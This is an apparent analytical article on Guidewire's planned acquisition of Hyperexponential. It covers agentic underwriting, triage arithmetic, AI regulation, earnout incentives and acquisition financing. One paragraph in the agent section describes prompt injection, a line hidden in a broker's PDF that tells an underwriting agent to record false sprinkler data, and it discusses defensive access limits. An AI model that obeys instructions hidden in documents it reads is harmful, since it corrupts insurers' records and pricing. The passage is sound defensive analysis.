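Guidewire had also been putting more into its partner program. In October 2025, it removed the fees for its online partner courses and announced that it would expand its Marketplace Summit, recently held in London, globally (Guidewire, 2025). On the day it agreed to buy Hyperexponential, it launched what it called an open platform for agentic insurance (Guidewire, 2026). If the platform is in practice open to other companies' agents, Hyperexponential could have connected its agents to Guidewire's core system without being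 part of the company.

But the alliance gave Guidewire little control. Hyperexponential decided what to build next and which core systems to support first. It could have raised its prices, built products that competed with Guidewire's or sold itself to another supplier of core systems. Its investors would eventually want to sell their shares, so a sale to a competitor was a realistic risk, although neither chief executive mentioned it in the statements Lagonsin quoted.

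An alliance also keeps the two companies' revenue separate. If an insurer pays Hyperexponential $1 million a year for pricing software that works well with PolicyCenter, Guidewire may find it easier to keep that insurer, but the $1 million counts toward Hyperexponential's ARR, not Guidewire's. Guidewire may have wanted such revenue to support its own growth.

Guidewire could also have gone beyond the existing alliance without buying all of Hyperexponential. It could have bought a minority stake, resold Hyperexponential's software under its own contracts, paid for a deeper connection between the products, or asked for the right to match any other buyer's offer. These options would have cost less than $1.7 billion, but Hyperexponential would have had to agree to them. Its shareholders might have refused a right to match because it can discourage other bidders.

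### The case for buying

Buying Hyperexponential gives Guidewire a working product, the people who made it and contracts with large commercial insurers all at once. Guidewire can start selling the software to its own customers as soon as the deal closes. It also gets experience with the London market's pricing problems, which would take a long time to gain by hiring people one at a time.

Rosenbaum told investors and customers in October that the companies together were well placed to supply AI made specifically for insurance and would transform commercial underwriting. In December, when Guidewire reported its quarterly results, he pointed to the more than 3,500 insurance professionals at its October conference as a sign of the industry's momentum around AI, according to 24/7 Wall St. That attendance suggests that insurers are interested, but it doesn't show that they want to buy their pricing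 software and their core system from the same company.

The first argument against buying is the price, about six times what Guidewire paid for Cyence. Guidewire also has to combine the two businesses while both keep serving their customers. 24/7 Wall St. reported that investors were weighing the integration costs and a reduction of about $15 million in adjusted operating income.

Much of what Guidewire is buying also depends on employees who could leave. Actuaries who can program and programmers who understand insurance are hard to replace. Presumably for this reason, Guidewire tied some of Cyence's shares to retention, and EconoTimes listed "certain retention amounts" among the possible adjustments to Hyperexponential's price. Such payments can keep people for a few years but don't ensure that they will enjoy working for a larger company.

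Guidewire's earlier purchases don't show whether this one will work. Guidewire sold products from both FirstBest and Cyence, under its own name or theirs, but it still needed to make another purchase after each. Hyperexponential comes with more evidence of use, including the models at Aviva and Allianz Commercial, than those companies' announcements offered.

### What an owner can do that a partner can't

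Guidewire doesn't seem to need to own Hyperexponential to make a basic connection between their systems. A partner's software can send the agreed premium and terms to PolicyCenter and, with the insurer's permission, receive claims from ClaimCenter. Software companies build such connections without buying each other. This weakens what would be the strongest technical argument for ownership, that the two systems can't work together properly without it.

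Ownership helps more when both products have to change together. Suppose Hyperexponential adds a field that records which parts of a factory have sprinklers, but the insurer's version of PolicyCenter has only a yes-or-no field. If Hyperexponential were just a partner, it would have to ask Guidewire to change PolicyCenter and wait, perhaps behind requests from much larger customers. As the owner, Guidewire can schedule both changes for the same release, but insurers that have customized PolicyCenter may still need to update their own systems to benefit.

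The two companies may also disagree about whether a shared project is worth the money. Suppose a connection costs $5 million to build and would earn Hyperexponential $3 million and Guidewire $4 million. The total gain of $7 million justifies building it, but neither company would pay for it alone. They could split the cost under a contract, though each would have a reason to understate its expected gain so that the other paid more. A single owner would only have to compare the total gain with the cost. This argument is stronger when there are many such projects, and connecting AI agents to a core system may require many.

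Sales are a weaker argument for buying the company, because Guidewire could have offered customers one contract and one support line by reselling Hyperexponential's software. It could also have given a discount to insurers that bought both products, if the two companies had agreed on how to share it.

Only an owner can permanently keep Hyperexponential from a competitor and collect all the profit from its growth. An exclusive partnership would eventually expire, and a minority stake would bring only part of the profit. Insurers don't directly benefit from these advantages, and they could lose if Guidewire put less work into connecting Hyperexponential to other core systems. The FirstBest purchase is weak evidence against that, since Guidewire's 2016 announcement presented FirstBest's software as a fit for PolicyCenter "or other policy admin systems".

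## How AI agents would connect pricing to the core system, and the evidence that they help

Projects involving AI agents are the most likely to need changes in both companies' products. An agent that handles a submission needs both Hyperexponential's pricing models and the policies and claims in the core system. Guidewire calls this agentic underwriting and describes the agents as working alongside underwriters and actuaries.

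That leaves open how much the agents would do alone. Santhirasenan told Hyperexponential's customers in July that he envisaged AI doing the underwriting work while people direct it, Camps reported. McKinsey's *The future underwriting operating system* proposes a similar division, in which software would handle routine business from the first email to the issued policy and underwriters would concentrate on complex decisions and the portfolio. All three descriptions keep people involved in difficult risks, but they may differ on easy ones, such as an unchanged renewal. Hyperexponential designed hyperoperator to quote some easy risks without an underwriter, whereas "alongside" could mean that a person approves every quote or only checks a sample.

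### One renewal, from email to policy

Suppose the furniture manufacturer's policy is due for renewal and the company wants to add a third site. The broker emails a new submission. According to Hyperexponential, an underwriter can start hyperoperator by forwarding that email, or work with it through Microsoft Teams or Slack. The agent turns the attachments into a record and checks whether another broker has already submitted the same customer.

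It then has to find the manufacturer in the core system. This can go wrong if the submission uses a trading name and the old policy uses the parent company's. A wrong match is worse than no match, because the agent would attach another company's claims to the file. Data suppliers can help. Moody's, which appears in Hyperexponential's *Partners and Ecosystem*, offers name matching and data on 525 million companies and other entities.

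With the right match, the agent can draw the old policy from PolicyCenter and the claims from ClaimCenter. The broker's list might show one fire in five years, which cost $40,000. ClaimCenter might show that the cost has since grown to $180,000, because smoke ruined the stock next door. Actuaries usually give a single customer's record only part of the weight in a price, since one factory has so few claims. Suppose the pricing model gives that record 20% of the weight and gives the other 80% to an average of $90,000 a year for similar factories. If the insurer again needs 40% of the premium for expenses and profit, the two versions of the history lead to different prices:

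| Source of the claims history | Customer's yearly average | Expected claims | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's list | $8,000 | $73,600 | $122,667 |
| Core system | $36,000 | $79,200 | $132,000 |

A careful underwriter would look up the fire by hand and get the second price. With a direct connection, the insurer would get that price even when the underwriter is too busy to look.

The agent passes these values to the pricing model. According to Wilson, the Calculation Engines apply the insurer's referral and authority rules as well as its rates, so the agent doesn't have to work out who may approve the quote. The agent then drafts a decision. It might propose renewal at $132,000 and note that the third site takes the insured value above the underwriter's limit. The file would then go to a senior colleague, who could approve the draft, change it or turn the risk down.

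Finally, the software writes the result back to PolicyCenter. If it sends only the premium and the terms, the insurer still has two sets of records. To avoid that, it must also send the model's price, the model's version, and any discount with the reason for it. Once claims arrive, an actuary could compare the factories that got discounts with the rest without searching for workbooks.

The connection would help much less with new customers, because their claims history is with their previous insurers. The agent would have to rely on the broker's documents, as an underwriter does now. The insurer's claims from similar factories are useful for building the pricing model, but actuaries can load that data every few months without a live connection. The connection therefore matters most for renewals, changes during the policy year and companies that already buy something else from the same insurer.

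### Which links exist

Hyperexponential's half of this flow is further along. Customers already use its agents to read submissions and assess risks. When hyperoperator launched in July, it was still due to enter a controlled rollout. In a later recap, Camps described the rollout as under way with selected customers. In a 40-minute demonstration at the launch, staff showed the agent completing a routine risk and then working through a harder one that needed an underwriter. Hyperexponential's *Elevating the craft of underwriting* shows the kind of screen an underwriter might see in the morning, with three cyber submissions already priced and a fourth marked for review. Insurers can set when agents act, escalate or stop, with different settings for each line of business, level of authority, stage and type of risk.

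Guidewire introduced its Agentic Framework in August 2026 as part of its Qusar release. The company says the framework gives AI agents secure, real-time access to the core system's policy, claims and billing data, and lets insurers choose an AI model for each task. The framework runs on Guidewire's cloud platform, so an insurer that still runs PolicyCenter on its own machines would presumably have to move to Guidewire's cloud first.

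Guidewire also introduced three agents of its own. One summarizes claims, one takes a claimant's first report of a loss by voice, and one helps staff change existing policies. None of them prices a new commercial risk. In August, the two claims agents had restricted availability, and only early-access customers could use the third. Guidewire's legal notice also listed the framework's general availability as a forward-looking statement, meaning it might not happen as planned.

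ProNavigator is Guidewire's tool for searching an insurer's guidelines. Guidewire (2026) announced in November that Gore Mutual, a Canadian insurer, had deployed it to speed up underwriting and claims decisions. An AI agent could run the same search while it handles a submission.

The two companies had also started to connect their products before the deal. Hyperexponential joined Guidewire's partner program between May and July 2024 to develop integrations for Guidewire's cloud, Guidewire reported at the time. Guidewire's marketplace page for the product, *hyperexponential*, lists PolicyCenter as the Guidewire product it works with, but not ClaimCenter. An insurer that wants claims history to reach the pricing model may therefore have to arrange that itself.

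| Step | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Read the submission | In use at Hyperexponential's customers |
| Search underwriting guidelines | In use through ProNavigator |
| Draw policy and claims history | Possible through Guidewire's framework; a ready-made link to Hyperexponential's agents is a plan |
| Call the pricing model | In use inside Hyperexponential's software |
| Draft a decision and pass it to a person | Hyperoperator, in a limited rollout when last reported |
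| Write the terms to PolicyCenter | Partner integration listed |
| Keep the price, the reasons and later claims in one record | Plan |

The parts needed for pricing and for the core system mostly exist, but the work of connecting them remains. Guidewire seems to be at an early stage of that work. The day after the deal, Hughes (2026), in *Guidewire eyes AI agents as consumers of platform*, quoted Rosenbaum as saying that the company was "starting to think about" AI agents as direct users of its platform. An earlier Guidewire announcement described an agent framework that would focus first on developers' efficiency and on tools for underwriters and claims adjusters. The developer tools came out with Qusar.

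### Two sets of controls

Both companies have software for coordinating agents. Hyperexponential has hyperoperator and Workflow Builder, and Guidewire has the Agentic Framework. Either company's software could run the renewal described above. Hyperoperator could get data from the core system, or an agent in Guidewire's framework could get a price from Hyperexponential's engines. Guidewire will have to choose between them or let insurers choose, and the choice affects where an insurer keeps its rules.

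Suppose an insurer has set a rule in Hyperexponential's software that discounts above 10% need a senior colleague's approval. An underwriter gives 10% off. Two weeks after the policy starts, someone uses Guidewire's policy-change assistant to take another 5% off the premium. The total discount from the model's price is now 14.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), and no senior colleague has seen it. Staff can already make this mistake without AI, but agents that complete changes faster would let more through. The core system could catch these mistakes by checking every premium change against the same rule. Building that check requires joint work on the two products, which is easier under one owner.

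Access to the core system also creates a security problem. A broker's email comes from outside the insurer, and language models can mistake text in a document for an instruction. Someone could hide a line in a PDF instructing the agent to record sprinklers in every hall. An agent that only drafts a file can do limited damage, since an underwriter may notice the error, but one that can also change policies or open other customers' claims could do much more. Insurers can reduce the danger by giving the agent that reads emails read-only access to the records of the customer in question and no others. Fixed pricing and authority rules also help, because a sentence in a PDF can't raise an approval limit, though these rules don't catch a false statement about sprinklers.

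### Ranking 1,000 submissions

Agents can help an insurer answer more submissions and pick the right ones. Hyperexponential (2025) advertised Triage for both purposes, but one benefit can be much larger than the other.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 submissions a month. It would want to insure 100 of them if it knew all the facts, but its underwriters only have time to read 300. If they read submissions in random order, they would find about 30 of the 100. If a ranking put 80 of the 100 in the top 300, they would find 80 in the same time.

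Now suppose the insurer uses agents only to save time. Ryu put reading and routing at the first 20% of underwriting work. If that means 20% of underwriters' time and agents take over all of it, the team could handle 1.25 times as many submissions (1 ÷ 0.8). It would read 375 instead of 300 and find 37 or 38 good ones. A ranking beats the time saving if it puts at least 38 good submissions in the top 300. The assumed ranking puts 80 there, but that figure is invented, and an insurer would have to measure its own.

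Even the good ranking puts 20 submissions worth insuring in the bottom 700. If the insurer merely leaves those 700 unread, an underwriter with spare time can still find some of the 20. If an agent automatically declines all 700, the insurer loses a fifth of the business it wanted, even though 680 of the declines, or 97%, are correct. Declining 700 at random would be correct 90% of the time, because most submissions are unsuitable. The share of correct declines is therefore a poor measure of a ranking, and the share of good submissions that reach an underwriter is a better one.

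To estimate that share, the insurer has to read some of the submissions it would otherwise ignore. A random sample of 50 from the bottom 700 would contain one or two good ones on average, which is too few to judge a ranking by. After a year of monthly samples, the underwriters would have read 600 and could expect to have found about 17 good ones. Each sample would leave 50 fewer places that month for submissions the software ranked higher. Some insurers may not want to give up those places, because the only benefit is a better ranking later.

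### What would change for brokers

A broker usually prefers a quick refusal to silence. If the furniture manufacturer's policy expires in 30 days and an insurer declines on the first day, the broker has 29 days to find another. If the submission sits unread and the broker gives up on day 20, only ten days are left. Faster declines would help the brokers who sent most of the 900 unsuitable submissions in the example, which is the favorable side of the change Snape asked about in October.

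When software wrongly rejects a good risk, the outcome depends on what other insurers do. Suppose the broker sends the manufacturer's submission to five insurers, and each reads 30% of what it receives in random order. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one underwriter reads it is about 83%. If each insurer instead uses a ranking that finds 80% of good risks, and the rankings make unrelated mistakes, that chance rises above 99.9%.

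But if all five use the same software with similar settings, they may all make the same mistake. If their rankings agree completely, the chance is just 80%, slightly worse than with random order. The same factory could also fail every year, because its submission hasn't changed. Insurers write their own appetite rules and pricing models in Hyperexponential's software, which should make their rankings differ, but they have less control over shared parts, such as the agent that reads the attachments or the outside data about a building.

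The presentation of a submission may also matter more. An experienced underwriter can tell a bad factory from a good one with a badly scanned survey. If the software can't read the scan and treats missing sprinkler details as no sprinklers, the good factory drops in the ranking. A large broker can pay for clean, structured submissions, while a small local one may keep sending whatever its customer provides. Insurers could limit this problem by having the agent request the missing page before it ranks the file, and by giving brokers the name of someone who can reopen a decline. Some brokers will also learn which phrases move a submission up the queue, which would gradually make the ranking less accurate unless the insurer checks those phrases against the documents.

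### Measured results and estimates

No one could yet have measured the combined product's effect, because the companies were still separate in early December 2026. The available evidence covers only parts of the process, and much of it comes from suppliers.

Analysts' opinions are the weakest evidence that the agents help. Karlyn Carnahan of Celent, a research firm that covers financial technology, commented in both companies' launch announcements for their agent products, which came out less than four weeks apart. Carnahan said in Hyperexponential's that most insurers overestimate how far they have got with AI, and in Guidewire's praised the Agentic Framework for letting insurers use AI inside their existing systems. Both remarks are plausible, but neither is supported by figures. McKinsey's proposal is also limited as evidence, because it is an argument about how insurers could organize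 the work, and a well-designed process can still produce bad prices.

Suppliers give numbers, but often about something other than underwriting. Guidewire said that in its internal tests of standard configuration tasks, its developer assistants helped teams deliver software more than 40% faster than generic coding assistants did. Faster delivery could give insurers new connections sooner, which would help with the missing work described above, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of quotes. Guidewire also wrote that decisions that once took days can happen in minutes, but gave no measured example. Its named customer, the Automobile Club of Southern California, reported better efficiency from AI claim summaries and other tools but gave no figure.

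Suppliers mostly offer estimates of how much their products improve loss ratios. Hyperexponential's partner directory credits Akur8, which automates the building of pricing models, with boosting "loss ratio improvement potential" by 2–4%. This is an estimate of potential, and it concerns statistical models that actuaries build, so it can't support a claim about agents. The 2–3% improvement that Hyperexponential advertises is no better supported.

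None of these figures is an error rate for an agent, and even an agent that is highly accurate at each step could make errors in many files. The renewal has about six steps that can go wrong: reading, matching, fetching the history, pricing, drafting and writing back. If each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right about 89% of the time (0.98⁶), so about 114 of every 1,000 files would contain at least one error. An underwriter who caught three-quarters of those files would miss 28 or 29. People also tend to check less carefully when most of the drafts they see are correct, so the share they catch could fall as the agent improves.

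There is also little evidence of how many insurers use such agents. Hyperexponential wrote in July 2026 that most insurers had experimented with AI but few had moved it into live underwriting. The company gave no figures, and it sells products meant to solve that problem.

An insurer could get better evidence fairly quickly by sending a random half of its submissions through the agent and the rest through its usual process. Senior underwriters would review completed files from both groups without knowing which group each file came from. With 500 files in each group, the insurer could reliably tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. It could compare response times within weeks, though comparing loss ratios would again take years.

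### Who answers for the decision

Few rules apply specifically to AI in commercial property-and-casualty underwriting, because most of the stricter ones protect individuals. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when insurers use it to assess or price individuals for life and health insurance, which excludes a factory's fire policy. In August 2025, the European insurance regulator, EIOPA, published an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI uses outside the high-risk category. EIOPA asks insurers to keep records, maintain the quality of their data and have people oversee the systems, in proportion to the risk.

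US states regulate insurance, and in December 2023 their regulators issued a model bulletin on AI through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. About half the states had adopted it by 2025. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written program for its AI systems, with senior managers in charge, and should examine systems it buys from other companies. Colorado's 2021 law on unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms exempts most commercial insurance but covers some small-business policies with premiums of up to $10,000 a year. Older rules can matter more in daily work. Many states require insurers to file rates for ordinary commercial policies, so an AI agent there can't offer a discount that the filing doesn't permit.

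British regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI, including a regime that makes named senior managers personally accountable for their part of the business. An insurer that lets AI agents quote without an underwriter therefore still needs a manager who can explain how it tested them and can turn them off.

In all these places the insurer answers to its customer and its regulator, whichever company made the software. Suppose an agent quotes the furniture manufacturer $123,000 instead of $132,000 because it relied on the broker's list of claims. If the customer accepts, the insurer will normally have to honor the price. It might recover some money from the supplier, but software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability. With separate suppliers, Hyperexponential could blame the data from the core system, and Guidewire could blame the way the agent requested it. After the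 purchase, the insurer would at least deal with one company.

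## The cash price, the loan and the earnout

Guidewire agreed to pay $1.7 billion in cash at closing and up to $400 million later to become that one supplier. By October 2017, its only purchases above $100 million had been Cyence and ISCS, a claims software seller that it bought for $160 million, according to 451 Research's *Guidewire’s Cyence experiment*. Hyperexponential's cash price is four times the combined price of those two, and Guidewire is borrowing more than half of it.

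### From the base price to the final price

EconoTimes reported that Guidewire is buying all the issued shares of Hyperexponential Ltd. Guidewire therefore gets the whole company, including its debts. Hyperexponential's contracts with insurers normally continue, although some may let the customer leave if the owner changes.

The $1.7 billion is a base price, which the two sides will adjust for working capital, cash, debt and "certain retention amounts". Buyers and sellers usually start from a company with no cash, no debt and a normal amount of working capital, then correct for what it really has at closing. With invented amounts, the calculation could look like this:

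| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base price | $1,700 million |
| Cash in Hyperexponential's accounts | +$50 million |
| Debt | −$10 million |
| Working capital below the agreed level | −$5 million |
| Retention payments that the sellers fund | −$20 million |
| Price at closing | $1,715 million |

Guidewire would pay for the $50 million in Hyperexponential's bank accounts because it would acquire that cash along with the company. The two prices given for Cyence also differed because of acquired cash.

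Working capital is roughly what customers owe a company minus its unpaid bills. The working-capital adjustment cancels what Hyperexponential could otherwise gain by leaving, say, $5 million of bills unpaid until after closing. Without the adjustment, the extra $5 million in cash would raise the price, and Guidewire would also have to pay the bills.

The table assumes the sellers bear the cost of the retention payments, but EconoTimes didn't report how the two sides will split it. Companies typically estimate all these items at closing and correct the price a few months later, once accountants have checked the figures. Hyperexponential had raised less than $90 million in total, so its cash is unlikely to change the $1.7 billion price by more than a few percent.

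### How the earnout divides the risk

The further $400 million is an earnout, which Guidewire will pay only if Hyperexponential meets agreed targets for recurring revenue after closing. secwatch.observer calls the targets "specified", so the contract must contain numbers, but neither secwatch.observer nor EconoTimes gives the numbers, the dates or the payment for partly meeting the targets. These terms may stay secret, because American companies have to file their major purchase agreements but can redact terms that would help competitors.

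An earnout is useful when a buyer and a seller disagree about growth. Suppose the earnout pays either the full $400 million or nothing, and Hyperexponential's shareholders put the chance of meeting the targets at 80% while Guidewire puts it at 30%.

| | Shareholders' estimate | Guidewire's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of payment | 80% | 30% |
| Expected payment | $320 million | $120 million |
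| Expected total price | $2.02 billion | $1.82 billion |

If the shareholders wanted at least $1.95 billion and Guidewire would pay at most $1.85 billion, they couldn't agree on a fixed price. But both could accept this offer, because they wouldn't have to settle their disagreement about growth before signing.

The earnout only partly protects Guidewire. If Hyperexponential stops growing right after closing, Guidewire saves $400 million but has already paid $1.7 billion. The sellers also take a risk, because they would lose the payment if Guidewire ran the business badly. This risk matters most to investors such as Battery Ventures, who will have no say in how Guidewire manages the business.

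When Guidewire bought Cyence, about 8% of the price was in shares that depended on milestones, which 451 Research described as an earnout. Hyperexponential's earnout could make up 19% of the total price. Guidewire paid for almost half of Cyence in shares, so Cyence's owners kept a stake in Guidewire's performance. Hyperexponential's shareholders get cash, and only the earnout depends on later events.

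### What the expected price is

Headlines about the deal gave a price of up to $2.1 billion, which includes the full $400 million earnout. The expected price is $1.7 billion plus the probability-weighted average payout from the earnout. If that average is $200 million, the expected price is $1.9 billion.

An average payout of half the earnout could mean a certain payment of $200 million or an even chance of $400 million and nothing. The expected price is the same, but in the second case Guidewire has to be ready to pay twice as much. The delay also lowers the cost. If Guidewire could earn 8% a year on its money, paying $200 million two years after closing would be equivalent to paying about $171 million at closing, which would make the expected price about $1.87 billion.

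Half may be too high. SRS Acquiom, which represents sellers after a deal closes, estimated in 2023 that earnouts outside the life sciences paid about 21 cents per dollar of the maximum. At that rate, Hyperexponential's shareholders would get $84 million from the earnout, and the total price would be about $1.78 billion.

That average is a rough guide to this deal. SRS Acquiom mostly works on much smaller purchases, and the earnout targets in them varied in difficulty. Some sellers accept targets they expect to miss because the rest of the price already satisfies them, while others negotiate targets so easy that the earnout is effectively a delayed payment. Recurring revenue is also easier to forecast than the success of a new product, since most insurers renew their software contracts. Without knowing the targets, nobody outside the deal can tell whether Hyperexponential's shareholders are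 likely to do better than average.

Guidewire will probably have to disclose roughly how much of the earnout it expects to pay. Under American accounting rules, a buyer records an earnout at its estimated value when a purchase closes and revises the estimate every quarter if the earnout is payable in cash. If Guidewire recorded $100 million, it would be expecting to pay about a quarter of the maximum, or slightly more after allowing for the delay. If Hyperexponential grew faster than expected, Guidewire would have to raise the estimate, which would lower its reported profit.

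### How an earnout can distort decisions

The earnout formula matters to everyone who works on the product after closing. Suppose the earnout pays nothing if Hyperexponential's ARR is $150 million or less on a certain date, pays the full $400 million at $200 million, and rises evenly in between. Each $1 million of ARR in that range would then earn the former shareholders $8 million. If the earnout instead paid everything at $200 million and nothing below it, a single $1 million contract could determine whether they receive the $400 million.

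The earnout would give Hyperexponential's managers a reason to raise ARR in ways that don't help Guidewire. An insurer might normally pay $1 million a year for three years, plus $600,000 for installation. Hyperexponential could instead install the software for free and charge $1.2 million a year. The insurer would pay $3.6 million either way, but ARR would be $200,000 higher because only the subscription counts toward it. Under the sliding formula, the former shareholders would get another $1.6 million, while Guidewire would earn nothing extra from the customer.

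Neglected work could cost Guidewire more. A connection that brings claims from ClaimCenter into the pricing models might take two years to attract new customers. If the earnout ends before then, managers who hold a share of it would prefer their programmers to finish a feature that one large insurer wants now. Guidewire, however, would be tempted to delay sales near the measurement date, because postponing a $1 million contract by a few weeks could save it $8 million. Purchase agreements often forbid buyers from doing this deliberately, but it can be hard to prove why a contract was late.

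Combining the businesses adds a further problem, because the earnout depends on how Guidewire divides a discount between products sold together. Suppose an insurer would pay $4 million a year for PolicyCenter and $2 million for Hyperexponential's software, and Guidewire offers both for $5 million. Hyperexponential's share is $1.67 million if Guidewire spreads the discount in proportion, but $1 million if it takes the whole discount off the pricing software. Under the same formula, that choice changes the earnout by $5.3 million for a single customer.

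The contract could set a rule for splitting such sales. It could also keep Hyperexponential separate until the last measurement date, which would make its revenue easy to count but delay the joint work that is the best reason to own the company.

Travis Laster, a Delaware judge, wrote in 2009 that an earnout often turns a disagreement over price into a later lawsuit over the outcome. This happened after Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion plus up to $2.35 billion more if Auris met certain targets. Johnson & Johnson already had a surgical robot in development. It tested the two robots against each other, then combined the projects, and Auris missed its targets. In 2024 another Delaware judge ruled that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promises to support Auris's robot, and awarded the former shareholders more than $1 billion. Johnson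 & Johnson appealed.

Guidewire is in a similar position because it owns PricingCenter. If it moved some of Hyperexponential's programmers to a merged pricing product and recurring revenue then fell short, the former shareholders could argue that Guidewire had caused the shortfall. A revenue target is less open to dispute than one based on a robot's development because contracts are documented, but the two sides could still disagree about which contracts count.

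### The $1 billion loan

Guidewire plans to pay the $1.7 billion with a $1 billion loan from Bank of America and Citibank and about $700 million of its own cash. The loan is a senior secured term loan A, according to secwatch.observer. If Guidewire doesn't repay it, the lenders can claim assets the company has pledged, and they come ahead of creditors without such a claim. "Term loan A" usually means that banks provide the loan themselves and the borrower repays part of it in installments.

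secwatch.observer gives the maturity date as 2 December 2029. Since software writes its summaries, the date deserves a check, and three years is short for a loan of this kind. An older contract probably explains it. Guidewire's *Credit Agreement* (2024) has the date 2 December 2024 and names Bank of America as administrative agent and Citibank in a lesser role. The new loan's maturity is exactly five years after that date, and five years is a common length for such agreements. The banks have most likely added the loan to the existing agreement and kept its end date, so the reported maturity is believable.

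Guidewire will repay 5% of the $1 billion loan each year, or $12.5 million a quarter, starting after the fifth full quarter following the closing. If the deal closes in December 2026 and the loan follows Guidewire's financial quarters, that quarter would end in April 2028. Guidewire would make six or seven payments before the loan matures, totaling $75 million to $87.5 million, and would then owe more than $910 million at once. The 5% repayment rate is ordinary for a term loan A, though only secwatch.observer reports it.

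Neither secwatch.observer nor EconoTimes gives an interest rate. On the full $1 billion, each percentage point of interest would cost $10 million a year, so a 6% rate would cost $60 million. Banks usually set a floating rate on such loans, so the cost would probably rise and fall with market rates. Guidewire will also lose the income on the cash it spends. At a 4% return, $700 million would earn $28 million a year.

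### Guidewire's cash and existing debt

Guidewire already owed $690 million on convertible notes, which are bonds that investors can exchange for shares or their value under certain conditions. *Guidewire Software $690 million convertible senior notes offering*, published by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised representatives of the notes' first buyers, lists an interest rate of 1.25% and a due date in 2029. The interest comes to about $8.6 million a year. Investors accepted the low rate because they could also profit if the share price rose. opencapital.sh's *Guidewire Software GWRE Senior Long Term Notes* shows a debt of $677 million in mid-2026. Companies normally subtract part of the cost of issuing such notes from the amount on their books, which would account for the difference.

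On 30 April 2026, Guidewire had $1,146.8 million in cash and investments, down from $1,483.2 million nine months earlier. Only about $295 million of this was cash or cash equivalents, according to opencapital.sh. Guidewire must therefore sell some investments or wait for them to mature before it can pay its $700 million share.

| | 30 April 2026 | With the purchase added |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and investments | $1,147 million | $447 million |
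| Convertible notes | $690 million | $690 million |
| Term loan | None | $1,000 million |
| Cash minus debt | $457 million | −$1,243 million |

The right-hand column leaves out fees, price adjustments and everything Guidewire has earned or spent since April. Its free cash flow was negative in the quarter to October, which 24/7 Wall St. linked partly to acquisition costs. Even so, the purchase will clearly take Guidewire from having more cash than debt to owing over $1.2 billion more than it has in cash.

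The loan and the notes, about $1.6 billion of debt in total, both come due in 2029. If Guidewire's share price is high enough, the holders of the notes may choose to convert them. Otherwise Guidewire will need cash or new loans at that year's interest rates. The earnout could take up to $400 million before then, almost as much as the remaining cash shown in the table. Guidewire can use three years of profits toward these payments, but it will probably have to refinance some of the debt.

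### A purchase without closing conditions

EconoTimes reported that, according to Guidewire's filing, the purchase has no closing conditions and doesn't depend on the money from the loan. Many purchase agreements let a buyer withdraw if a regulator objects or the business deteriorates badly before closing, but Guidewire can't withdraw on those grounds. If an insurer worth $8 million of ARR, about a tenth of Hyperexponential's apparent total, had left in November, Guidewire would still have to pay the base price, although the loss might reduce the earnout. Guidewire might recover some money if the sellers had made false statements in the contract.

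The banks' commitment has conditions, which EconoTimes described as customary and limited. Large banks rarely withdraw from a commitment with so few conditions, but Guidewire, rather than Hyperexponential's shareholders, bears the small risk that they refuse to lend while it still has to buy. On the April figures, Guidewire would then be about $553 million short even if it spent all its cash and investments, and it would have to borrow elsewhere or sell new shares quickly.

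Sellers value certainty, so a buyer that can't back out may win against one that offers slightly more. Staff and customers also spend less time wondering whether the sale will happen. Guidewire could have had this in mind when it accepted the terms.

British merger rules help make such a deal possible because companies generally don't need approval before completing a purchase. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's merger regulator, can still investigate afterward and order the buyer to keep the businesses separate while it does. An investigation would delay Guidewire in integrating the two products, and Guidewire wouldn't get the purchase price back.

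In October, Guidewire expected to close the deal in its second fiscal quarter, which runs from November 2026 to January 2027. By 3 December, 24/7 Wall St. was reporting that the deal was expected to close that month. Neither company had announced completion by 5 December.

### The cost to operating income

Investors were weighing a reduction of roughly $15 million in Guidewire's adjusted operating income. Operating income is profit before interest and tax, and the adjusted version typically leaves out costs such as employees' share awards and the gradual write-down of purchased software. 24/7 Wall St. didn't say what period the $15 million covers, but the most likely period is the rest of fiscal 2027.

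Guidewire can absorb a reduction of that size. StockStory put the company's adjusted operating income at $111.3 million in the quarter to July 2026, or 27.1% of revenue. At that rate, it would earn $445 million in a year, and $15 million is 3.4% of that. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because revenue was higher in that quarter than in the one before or the one after.

The reduction suggests that Hyperexponential spends more than it earns. Guidewire's growth forecast implies that Hyperexponential would add about $81 million of ARR. If the deal closes in mid-December, that ARR would produce roughly $50 million of revenue in the remaining seven and a half months or so of fiscal 2027. A loss of $15 million would then mean costs of about $65 million, or $1.30 per dollar of revenue. Some of those costs may be Guidewire's own integration spending, in which case Hyperexponential's loss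 is smaller.

Operating income excludes interest, so the loan adds a further expense. At an assumed rate of 6%, interest on the $1 billion loan would be about $37.5 million over the same seven and a half months, two and a half times the reported reduction.

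## Forecast growth, the implied price multiple and the response of investors and analysts

Guidewire took on these costs while its own growth was slowing. Its ARR grew 21% at constant exchange rates in the year to October 2025, according to Guidewire's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Growth was 19% in fiscal 2026, and in September Guidewire forecast about 18% for fiscal 2027. Adding Hyperexponential would raise that to about 24%.

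### The share-price falls of June and September

In spring 2026 a couple of large contracts were delayed past the end of Guidewire's quarter, according to a summary of the results by VectorShift, an AI software company. Short delays matter because ARR includes only the contracts in force on a single day. If an insurer signs a contract worth $10 million a year on 2 May instead of 29 April, April's ARR excludes the whole $10 million. April's ARR was $1.147 billion, so the delay would lower annual growth by about a percentage point.

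Guidewire published the results on 4 June, and its shares fell 11.1%, as StockStory's *Guidewire Software’s (NYSE:GWRE) Q1 CY2026* (2026) reported. Revenue was $372.5 million, above the $355.8 million analysts expected, and its revenue forecast for the next quarter was also slightly higher than expected. Guidewire raised its annual forecasts for revenue, operating income and cash flow but left its ARR forecast unchanged. The delayed contracts and the unchanged ARR forecast are the most likely reasons for the fall.

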